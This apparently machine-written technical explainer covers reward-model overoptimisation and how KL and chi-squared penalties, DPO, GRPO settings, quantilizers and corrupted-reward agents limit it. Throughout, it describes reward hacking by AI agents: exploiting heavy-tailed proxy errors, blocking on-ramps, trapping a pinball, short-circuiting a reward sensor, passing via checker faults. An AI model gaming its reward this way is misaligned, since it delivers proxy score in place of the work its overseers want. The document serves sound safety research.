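Suppose two reward models each have ten exploits among the ten thousand plans, placed at random and independently, and score every other plan correctly. If the agent uses the lower of the two scores, a plan remains an exploit only if both models overrate it. The expected number of such plans is 0.01, so the agent can usually search all the plans and find one worth almost 10. But reward models trained on the same comparisons may well make the same mistakes, and Gao and colleagues cite correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not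 carry over to human judgements. If both models have the same ten exploits, taking the lower score changes nothing, and the best n is still 9.

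## Penalties for moving away from a reference policy

Best-of-n restrains an optimiser by limiting how many outputs it can compare. A designer who trains a model can instead subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the reference policy π₀. The standard version looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = E_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where β is a positive number that sets the price of each nat. With β = 2, moving one nat further away is worthwhile only if it raises the average proxy value by more than 2. When developers train a language model against a reward model, π₀ is usually the model as it stood before this training.

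### The best policy under the penalty

The best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(U/β) and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{U(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{U(a)/\beta}$$

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the first formula gives U(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for U in the objective leaves

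$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy.

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their proxy values are 0, 1 and 2.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 10 | 46% | 31% | 23% |
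| 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |

This is a soft form of maximisation. Probability moves from lower-scoring answers to higher-scoring ones, but every answer that the reference policy allows keeps some probability. A very large β leaves the reference policy almost unchanged, and a β close to zero gives almost all the probability to the highest-scoring answer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result as the reference policy exponentially tilted by the reward.

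The effect of β depends on the scale of the proxy. Doubling both β and every proxy value leaves the best policy unchanged, so two teams that both use β = 0.1 may constrain their policies to very different degrees.

### The ten thousand plans under a penalty

The penalty works badly on the ten thousand plans. The table applies the formula to them, with a lower β meaning more optimisation.

| β | KL divergence | Chance of taking an exploit | Expected true value |
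|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| 100 | 0.001 nats | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| 50 | 0.009 nats | 0.7% | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0.39 nats | 10% | −5.4 |
| 10 | 6.2 nats | 93% | −92.3 |

No value of β does better than choosing a plan at random, although best-of-n reached 8.0 with the same proxy. The penalised objective has the same weakness as soft selection on raw scores, because an exploit's probability grows much faster than any ordinary plan's.

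In general, as 1/β increases, the expected true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance of V and U under the current policy. Weakening the penalty slightly therefore helps only if proxy and true value are positively correlated among the outputs the policy currently produces. Across all ten thousand plans the correlation is −0.09, because the proxy's enormous errors on ten plans outweigh its perfect scoring of the other 9,990.

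### Why independent light-tailed error does no harm

Suppose instead that the error X is independent of the true value V under the reference policy. Since U = V + X, the multiplier splits into two factors:

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} \times e^{X/\beta}$$

The first factor changes only the distribution of true values, and the second changes only the distribution of errors. The true value V therefore has the same distribution as it would if the designer had optimised V itself with the same β. If V is standard normal, its expected value under the best policy is 1/β for any error distribution for which a best policy exists.

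Kwa and colleagues conclude in Theorem 4 that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the expected true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Their printed proof is circular, because its last step assumes that the limit is infinite, but the result follows directly from the split above. As β falls, the factor e^(V/β) shifts more of the probability towards the highest true values.

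The theorem requires errors whose probability falls faster than exponentially, although it is stated for all light-tailed errors. If the probability density of large errors falls as e⁻ˣ, multiplying it by e^(x/β) gives a distribution that can be normalised only when β is above 1. At β = 1 or below there is no best policy, because the optimiser can always gain more proxy value than it loses to the penalty. With a standard normal V, the expected true value approaches 1 as β falls towards 1, which is the same ceiling that exponential error produced when the optimiser used a threshold.

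Even normally distributed error reduces the true value gained for a given KL divergence, because some of the divergence goes towards increasing the error. If the true value V and the error X are both standard normal and β = 0.5, the policy reaches an expected true value of 2 at a KL divergence of 4 nats. With an error-free proxy, it would reach 2 at 2 nats and about 2.8 at 4 nats.

### How heavy-tailed error defeats the penalty

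Suppose most outputs have no error, but errors of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on also occur. An error of size x has reference probability x⁻³, so an error of 1,000,000 has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Now move one thousandth of the probability to outputs with an error of 1,000,000 and scale down everything else evenly. The expected proxy value rises by about 1,000. The KL divergence is

$$0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-18}} + 0.999 \ln 0.999 \approx 0.0345 - 0.0010 = 0.0335 \text{ nats}$$

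The probability of these outputs has grown by a factor of 10¹⁵, but the KL divergence includes only the logarithm of that factor, about 35, multiplied by one thousandth. β would have to be about 30,000 for the penalty to cancel the gain. Even that would not be enough for larger errors, since moving one millionth of the probability to outputs with an error of a billion gives the same gain of 1,000 and adds only 0.00005 nats to the divergence.

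The cost depends heavily on how rare the error was to begin with.

| Reference probability of an error of size x | Cost of moving a thousandth of the probability to x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| x⁻³ | 0.034 nats |
| e⁻ˣ | about 1,000 nats |
| e^(−x²/2) | about 500 million nats |

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues extends this to any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean. For every level M and every ε > 0, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. The proof raises the total probability of values above t to c/t, which raises the mean by at least about c. The resulting KL divergence is at most about c/t times the logarithm of 1/Pr(X > t), where X follows the reference distribution. For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

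By Theorem 2, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the mean of a light-tailed distribution. For example, 0.0335 nats can raise the mean of a normal distribution by at most 0.26 standard deviations. The theorem also applies to the true value, V. If V is light-tailed and the proxy is heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy can have an enormous proxy value, while its true value is hardly any higher than the reference policy's. Its true value could be much lower if the outputs with huge errors are also very harmful.

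Language models choose one token at a time, and developers often penalise each choice separately. Theorem 3 shows that this makes no difference when the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof applies the distribution in Theorem 1 to whole texts and has the model choose each token with the probability implied by that distribution, given the tokens so far. The divergences at the individual tokens add up to the divergence for the whole text, so if the total is tiny, each of them is tiny too.

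### Whether training would find such a policy

Theorems 1 and 3 show that these policies exist, but they don't show that training would find them. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs that the model produces during training, and an output with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ will practically never appear. In the example, however, an error of 10 appears about once in a thousand samples. If the feature that causes this error can also cause larger ones, rewarding it could lead the model to the larger errors step by step.

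With a heavy-tailed proxy, Z is infinite, so the penalised objective has no best policy. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy value and the KL divergence would probably both grow during training, so the true value could grow too. They are more pessimistic when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as some do by adjusting β. The model can then raise its proxy value by making its rare exploits more extreme, but it must offset the added divergence by using exploits less often or giving up some of the quality of its ordinary answers. Once exploits supply most of the proxy value, giving up quality lowers that value less than using exploits less often. This argument is based on a simple model, not an experiment.

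A bounded reward prevents the effect described in Theorem 1. If every output scores between 0 and 1, moving one thousandth of the probability can raise the average score by at most 0.001. More generally, a policy 0.0335 nats from the reference policy can raise the average score by at most 13 per cent of the reward's range.

The bound has to apply to each output's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the average score makes the problem worse. A policy can then get nearly the maximum reward from a few extreme outputs with almost no KL penalty, so the objective doesn't reward moving further from the reference to improve its ordinary answers.

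The penalty can work on the ten thousand plans if the designer caps every proxy score at 10. An exploit then scores no more than the best ordinary plan, and β = 1 gives an expected true value of 7.9, almost as good as best-of-n with nine samples. Exploits are still dangerous under the cap, since β = 0.01 gives an expected true value of about −45.

Caps can also remove information the designer needs. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if its rewards were capped.

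### Penalising visited states with a different divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose two changes to the penalty. They first define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They then define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

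In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the true reward is higher when total commuting time is lower. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with shorter commutes when people drive normally. Cars trained on the proxy block the motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moves freely and average speed rises, but the drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

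This definition is stricter than overoptimisation, because true value can fall far from its peak without falling below the reference policy's. It also excludes some cases that a designer would care about. For example, the score for the ten thousand plans does not qualify as a proxy because its correlation with true value is slightly negative, but capping the score at 10 raises the correlation to 0.61.

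The first change is to compare the states the policies visit instead of the actions they choose. In a long task, small changes in action can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues simulate a controller that gives insulin to diabetic patients, with a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A controller that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses nearly the same actions as the reference controller, so a penalty on actions is small, but it leaves patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions can guarantee a limit on the loss of true reward.

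The second change is to replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = E_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} - 1\right]$$

Here π and π₀ stand for how often each policy visits a given state and takes a given action there. Chi-squared divergence penalises very unusual behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does, because it averages the probability ratio itself rather than the ratio's logarithm. In the example with an error of 1,000,000, the KL divergence is 0.0335, but the chi-squared divergence is about 10¹² and its square root is about 1,000,000.

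Their Theorem 5.1 explains why the square root matters. Let ΔV and ΔU be the changes in expected true and proxy reward relative to the reference policy, and let σ_V and σ_U be the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

We can see why by measuring both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The remainder also has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, so a policy at chi-squared divergence χ² from the reference can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ². Any gain in the proxy beyond √(1 − r²) × √χ² must therefore come from the true reward.

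The theorem suggests maximising the proxy minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_U√(1 − r²). A proxy with a higher correlation r needs a smaller penalty, but λ falls slowly at first. It is 0.87σ_U when r = 0.5 and still 0.44σ_U when r = 0.9. To set λ, the designer has to estimate r, which requires some knowledge of the true reward.

The theorem guarantees an improvement only if the right-hand side is above zero. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, some improvement is always possible if the scores have a lower limit. If z is an answer's proxy score in standard deviations above the average, the new policy can make each answer 1 + cz times as likely, with c small enough to keep every ratio positive. The expected true value then rises by exactly cr standard deviations. In longer tasks, there may be no policy that visits states in the required proportions, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that it is hard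 to guarantee an improvement in general.

### Results in five environments

Nobody can calculate directly how often a policy visits each state in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a second network to distinguish the current policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and used its output to estimate the probability ratio between them. They alternated between training this network and training the policy.

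They tested the penalties on traffic control, insulin control and three other environments. One is a simulated pandemic in which the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy omits the political cost. Another is a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The last is a chatbot, where a large reward model stands in for the true reward and a smaller one is the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

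| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
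| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

For the chatbot, penalising actions and penalising visited states are equivalent, because each conversation consists of one prompt and one answer. The difference would matter for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

Every policy trained without a penalty did far worse than the reference policy. With the best penalty, the insulin and traffic policies closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. For the pandemic, the best penalty was KL divergence over visited states without actions, which the table omits. The policy trained with it scored −10.24, closing only 21 per cent of the gap. For tomatoes, the penalised policy did better than one trained on the true reward, so the table's last column is not an upper limit.

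The evidence for penalising visited states is stronger than the evidence for replacing KL with chi-squared divergence. In the insulin task, the penalty on actions did no better than the reference policy, while both penalties that covered states as well as actions did much better. In the traffic task, however, penalising states alone did worse than penalising actions when both penalties used chi-squared. Replacing KL with chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato task. For the chatbot, the improvement of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between runs under the KL penalty.

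The table reports each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers identified using the true reward. A designer without the true reward might choose a poor strength. This is less of a problem for chi-squared divergence and visited states, which worked over a wider range of strengths.

Kwa and colleagues replied that KL divergence has the same weakness when measured over visited states. Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution, including the distribution of rewards over visited states, so a policy could still gain a great deal of proxy reward by visiting a few extreme states very rarely. Their objection, made to an earlier version of the work, applies to the KL columns of the table but not to chi-squared. If the proxy has a finite standard deviation σ_U under the reference policy, no policy can raise its mean by more than σ_U√χ². Theorem 5.1 does not cover heavy-tailed rewards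 that have no finite standard deviation.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known of several methods that use the solution of the penalised objective to avoid training a reward model. Rearranging the solution gives the proxy value of an answer as β ln(π*/π₀) plus a constant. When people compare two answers to the same question, the constant cancels, leaving only the difference between the two logarithms. DPO therefore adjusts the model's probabilities until these differences match people's choices.

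The objective behind DPO contains a KL penalty, but the resulting models still overoptimise. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, which sets the strength of the penalty. As the KL divergence grew, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most of the largest models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

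Summaries also tended to grow longer during training, but correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. A designer also could not find the peak from the usual training statistics, because a model's accuracy at predicting people's preferences was at most weakly related to the quality of its summaries.

The paper traces the problem to answers that nobody compared. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one judgement that the first is better than the second and one judgement the other way. DPO's training loss is lowest whenever the model has changed the probabilities of these two answers by the same factor. The model could give each of them a probability of one half, or move almost all the probability to the unjudged third answer. The formula assumes that the proxy is known for every answer, but real data cover only a tiny fraction of them.

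### The penalty in training reasoning models

Developers often train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Its original version included a KL penalty, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) says is meant to stabilise training, prevent excessive drift from the starting model and preserve that model's general abilities.

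Many recent training methods omit the penalty. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, removed it, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, calls doing so common practice. The report justifies this on the grounds that the model can then change more freely without overoptimisation or instability. *LORE* (2025), on a model that judges search results, argues that the penalty prevents a well-prepared model from finding better ways to reason. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omitted the penalty because the reference model did not fit in the available memory.

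*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits DAPO with record results, but these are weak evidence that the penalty has no value, because DAPO made several other changes when it dropped the penalty. DAPO also still limits how far each update can move the model from its previous version, though many small updates can add up to a large change.

Other developers keep a penalty but make it weak or vary it between subjects. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) retains the KL term and reports that different subjects benefit from different strengths. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none can work better. *Euston* (2026) trained a model to judge whether mathematical statements are true, using a coefficient of 0.001. Because such a low value lets the model change so much, it also measured the model's general abilities afterwards. These published methods do not show what companies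 do with models whose training they keep secret.

Removing the penalty can also make training fail. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without its KL term collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, and errors increased during training. But that penalty compared the model with the recent version that had produced the training samples, so the result shows the value of small updates more than of staying near a fixed reference policy.

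Where developers keep the penalty, it may not have the effect its formula implies. Most estimate the KL divergence from samples, and a common estimator can give very large weight to tokens the model has almost stopped using. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects this estimator. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* points out that a separate penalty on each token ignores how that token changes the text that follows, which resembles the problem of penalising actions instead of visited states.

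*ARMOR* (2026) found that raising β sharply reduced the KL divergence from the reference model but did much less to limit the divergence in the opposite direction, which is more sensitive to lost outputs. If a model stops producing half of what the reference model would write and rescales the probabilities of the rest, its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.69 nats, but the divergence in the opposite direction is infinite.

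*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a related weakness in training that rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. When each token is penalised, changing the few tokens of the final answer adds less penalty than changing the long reasoning before it. If the reference model gives one answer half the time, always giving that answer adds a penalty of only 0.69 nats, however long the reasoning is and even if the answer is wrong.

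A program that marks answers right or wrong gives a bounded reward, so the heavy-tailed effect in Theorem 1 cannot occur. If the reward is 1 for a passing answer and 0 otherwise, the best policy under any small penalty β is almost the reference policy restricted to passing answers. With a reference pass rate of 10 per cent, this restriction makes each passing answer 10 times as likely, at a distance of about 2.3 nats from the reference policy. The best policy is already close to this limit at β = 0.04, so lowering β to 0.001 hardly changes it.

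Removing the penalty completely makes every policy that always passes equally good by the proxy. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers passes by exploiting a fault in the checker. Under the penalised solution with a small β, the model would use that exploit in about one in 1,000 answers. Without a penalty, a model that used it every time would receive the same reward as one that solved every problem properly.

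## Choosing at random among the best actions: quantilizers

A KL penalty can let an exploit become billions of times more likely, because it penalises only the logarithm of the probability ratio. A quantilizer limits the ratio itself. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the design in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* summarises. If the reference distribution describes what people would do, the agent behaves like something between a person and a full maximiser. The proxy steers it towards useful actions, and the reference distribution makes bizarre ones unlikely.

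### A limit on every action

A quantilizer ranks actions by expected proxy value and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a fraction q of the probability in a reference distribution π₀. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities, so an action a in the top fraction has probability π₀(a)/q. If only part of an action's reference probability fits within the fraction q, that action gets the remaining probability, and lower-ranked actions get none. With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from π₀. As q approaches 0, it takes the highest-scoring action with nonzero probability under π₀.

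No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as harm that the proxy leaves out. Multiplying π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

$$E_\pi[c] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\pi_0}[c]$$

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 thus has at most 10 times the expected cost of the reference distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are costly, but it requires that no action have a negative cost, since multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

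Suppose the cost of each of the ten thousand plans is its error, which is 200 for an exploit and 0 for any other plan. The average cost under the reference distribution is then 0.2.

| q | Chance of taking an exploit | Expected cost | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| 15% | 0.7% | 1.3 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 1% | 2 | 8.4 |
| 5% | 2% | 4 | 7.6 |
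| 1% | 10% | 20 | −1.0 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 200 | −100 |

The expected cost equals its upper limit of 0.2/q in every row, because all ten exploits are in the top fraction and each becomes 1/q times as likely. True value is highest when q is about 15 per cent. When q is below about 2.2 per cent, the agent does worse than if it chose a plan at random.

Best-of-n with ten samples has the same largest probability ratio as a quantilizer with q = 10 per cent, and the same 1 per cent chance of taking an exploit. Its true value is lower (8.0 instead of 8.4) because it sometimes returns a plan from outside the top tenth.

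### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a particular sense. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the theorem and examines what happens without its premises. Write the true value as V = U − c. The theorem has three premises:

- The average cost under the reference distribution is at most some known number k.
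- The cost is never negative, so the proxy never understates the true value.
- The designer knows nothing else about the cost, and wants the best expected true value in the worst case.

Under these premises, some quantilizer has the best guarantee of any policy. A quantilizer with fraction q has an expected true value of at least its expected proxy value minus k/q.

To see why no policy does better, take any policy π and let a* be the action whose probability it raises most relative to the reference distribution π₀, by a factor of 1/q. The designer can't rule out that the whole cost falls on a*, with c(a*) = k/π₀(a*). The average cost under π₀ is then exactly k, and the expected cost under π is π(a*) × k/π₀(a*) = k/q. So π cannot guarantee an expected cost below k/q. The quantilizer with the same maximum ratio guarantees that its expected cost is at most k/q. It also has the highest expected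 proxy value of any policy within this limit, because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows.

A policy that uses an action with zero reference probability has no guarantee, because that action could do enormous harm without changing the average harm under the reference distribution. Carey points out that this affects many algorithms that combine imitation with optimisation. When actions vary continuously, any single action has zero probability, so an algorithm that picks the single action that best combines proxy value with similarity to human behaviour can do unlimited harm.

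Discarding the very top of the ranking as well helps only if we know that the exploits are there. In this example they are, so choosing at random between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the ten thousand plans would avoid every exploit and give a true value of about 9.5. If the exploits could be anywhere in the ranking, they could just as easily be between those percentiles, and the agent would have given up proxy value for no benefit.

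### When the proxy can also be too low

Carey still assumes that the error (proxy value minus true value) averages at most k over the reference distribution, but varies the limits on individual errors.

| Limits on individual errors | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| The proxy can be too low by at most c, and too high by any amount | A quantilizer |
| The proxy can be too high by at most c, and too low by any amount | Full maximisation or exact imitation |
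| No limit in either direction | Exact imitation |

In the case that favours quantilizers, the possible loss is (k + (1 − q)c)/q, which equals k/q only when c = 0. Even a small c matters, because if the proxy were slightly too low on nearly every plan, those errors could offset much larger ones in the other direction and leave the average unchanged. For the ten thousand plans with q = 0.1, letting the proxy be too low by as much as 1 (c = 1) raises the possible loss from 2 to 11 and lowers the guarantee from 8.4 to −0.6.

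If the proxy can overrate an action by at most c but underrate it without limit, a full maximiser is guaranteed at least the highest proxy value minus c, and imitation is guaranteed at least the average proxy value minus k. A quantilizer has a worse guarantee than the maximiser, because every action in its top fraction could be overrated by c while underrated actions lower down keep the average error small. If a designer knew only that the proxy overrated plans by 0.2 on average and none by more than 200, the guarantee would be −100 for full maximisation, 4.9 for imitation and about −190 for the quantilizer with q = 0.1. The quantilizer would actually get 8.4, but the designer wouldn't know enough to guarantee that.

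If the proxy's error can be arbitrarily large in either direction, any departure from the reference distribution can be ruinous. A policy that differs from it must take some action more often and another less often. A huge positive error on the first action can offset a huge negative error on the second, leaving the average error under the reference distribution unchanged.

Taylor's theorem therefore depends heavily on the premise that the proxy never understates true value. This is plausible for a limited task in which a good proxy omits some ways of causing harm and people's usual behaviour has no great hidden benefits. It is much less plausible for an agent with open-ended influence on the world, whose ordinary actions might have very good or very bad consequences that nobody has measured.

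### Three simulated tasks

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose proxies a standard learning algorithm could exploit. In Mountain Car, a car starts between two hills and should reach the finish as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right at each moment. In Hopper, a robot should stay upright and move forward, but the proxy measures how far it leans forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true objective subtracts a penalty for the time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers, where a player can collect points indefinitely.

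The demonstrations were of people playing each game. Carey recorded 901 attempts at Mountain Car himself, and he and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 attempts at Hopper in about four hours (though the paper's individual figures for them add up to 3,735). For Video Pinball, he used 380 games from an existing collection. Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate the demonstrations in the top fraction q by proxy value. The paper's text gives values of q between 0.125 and 0.5, but its plots show results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network trained on all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximise the proxy.

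The reinforcement learning agents exploited every proxy, reaching high proxy values but low true values. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents on every task.

The results were much weaker against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger values of q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too favourable.

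The results also don't match the theory, which gives a guarantee only for Video Pinball, the one task in which the proxy never understates true value. Quantilization worked best in Hopper. Carey notes that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas his networks only approximated one from a sample of demonstrations. The amount of training data may have mattered too, because a network that learns from only a few demonstrations may play badly even if they are all excellent. Keeping the top 1 per cent leaves 38 demonstrations for Hopper, but only nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball.

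### When the reward signal is corrupted

A household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, call a state corrupt when the reward the agent observes differs from the true reward. They first show that some assumption about the corruption is necessary. If any state could be corrupt in any way, the robot could not tell whether the false reward was the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

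They considered assuming that observed and true rewards never differ by more than some small ε, which would make full maximisation safe, but all their motivating examples violate this assumption. They instead assume that few states are corrupt, though the observed rewards in those states can be wrong by any amount. Suppose there are N states with rewards between 0 and 1, and at most m are corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there. Good states are also plentiful, in that for any δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

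Their agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. This differs slightly from Taylor's definition, because the agent uses a reward threshold in place of a fixed fraction. At least (1 − δ)N states reach the threshold. In the worst case, m of them are corrupt and worth nothing, while the rest are worth at least δ, so the expected true reward per step is at least

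$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{(1-\delta)N}\right)$$

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which guarantees a true reward of at least (1 − √(m/N))² per step. If 0.1 per cent of the states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with the best possible policy. Under the same conditions, agents that maximise either observed reward or their best estimate of true reward can lose almost all the achievable reward.

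Exploits also make up 0.1 per cent of the ten thousand plans, but the best strategy there keeps the top 15 per cent, whereas this threshold may keep as few as 3 per cent of the states. The shares differ because an exploit can do much more harm than a corrupt state. An exploit's harm is more than ten times the value of the best plan, while a corrupt state is worth 0 at worst, so choosing one loses about as much as choosing a good state gains.

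Everitt and colleagues also show that random choice may not help if the agent randomises over actions instead of the states they lead to. Suppose one action leads to a good state with a reward of just under 1, and a thousand others lead to the same corrupt state, which appears to give exactly 1. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will almost always end up in the corrupt state, as will one that chooses at random but makes higher-scoring actions more likely. An agent that chooses at random between the two states goes to the good one half the time. A quantilizer whose reference distribution gave every action equal probability would also fail, so Taylor's bound protects the designer only if the reference distribution makes harmful outcomes rare, even when many actions lead to them.

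The same problem arises when an agent cannot stay in one state and must choose among policies. Many high-scoring policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state by different routes. The general version of the agent therefore looks for policies that draw their reward from separate sets of states, chooses a state at random from all these sets, and follows the policy whose set contains it. This requires estimating the value of every fixed policy, and Everitt and colleagues say the definition is unsuitable for practical use.

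### Where the reference distribution comes from

A reference distribution is useful only if good actions are common enough in it for the agent to find them. Nearly all random motor commands would make a humanoid robot twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer based on them would need an extremely small q to make a cup of coffee. If people steering the robot by joystick succeed half the time, q = 25 per cent is small enough to select only successful attempts, provided the proxy scores them above the failures. Most proposals therefore start from human behaviour or a model trained to imitate it.

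The safety of such an agent depends on how often the people it imitates do harm. If one in a million of their actions is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may take a disastrous action once in a thousand choices. Over repeated choices, the ratios between the agent's action probabilities and theirs can also multiply.

MIRI gives the example of a system asked to cure cancer, which could reduce cancer rates by giving people another fatal disease. If this plan is very unlikely under the reference distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, however well it scores. MIRI makes a similar argument about delegation. An agent that only needs a good enough result might build a full maximiser to achieve it, but a quantilizer seldom does so if building one is very unlikely under the reference distribution. This argument is less reassuring for technical work, since engineers often write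 optimisation programs to solve problems, and a model of their behaviour would include this.

Learned imitation adds another risk, because the bound is relative to the model, not to the people it copies. If the model gives some action r times the probability that people do, the quantilizer can take it up to r/q times as often as they would. A model could give a probability of one in a million to an action that people take once in a billion choices and still predict human behaviour almost perfectly, so ordinary tests would not reveal the thousandfold error. Language models add a further complication because they learn from fiction as well as from records of what real people did.

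### How to set q

One way to use Taylor's guarantee is to choose the q that maximises expected proxy value minus k/q. If all actions have nearly the same proxy value, it is best to imitate the reference distribution, because optimising would add risk for little gain. If k is zero, it is safe to maximise over the actions that the reference distribution allows. An intermediate q is best when some fairly common actions score much higher than average. If every action with a high proxy value is an exploit, there may be no good q.

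For the ten thousand plans, the true k is 0.2, and the rule correctly picks q = 15 per cent. But the q it picks depends heavily on the estimate of k.

| Designer's estimate of k | q chosen | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 7.6 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 8.5 |
| Below about 0.09 | 0.1% | −100 |

An estimate five times too high does little harm, but if the estimate is less than half the true value, the exploits look worth the risk and the agent takes one every time.

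Estimating k from data is difficult because rare errors contribute all of it. Suppose the designer has experts judge 5,000 plans drawn independently at random. There is about a 12 per cent chance that the sample contains two exploits or fewer, which gives an estimate of 0.08 or less and leads to disaster. She could add a margin for sampling error, but that requires a limit on how bad an action can be. If the sample contains no exploits, she can be 95 per cent confident that they make up less than about 0.06 per cent of plans, but she has learned nothing about how much harm one would do.

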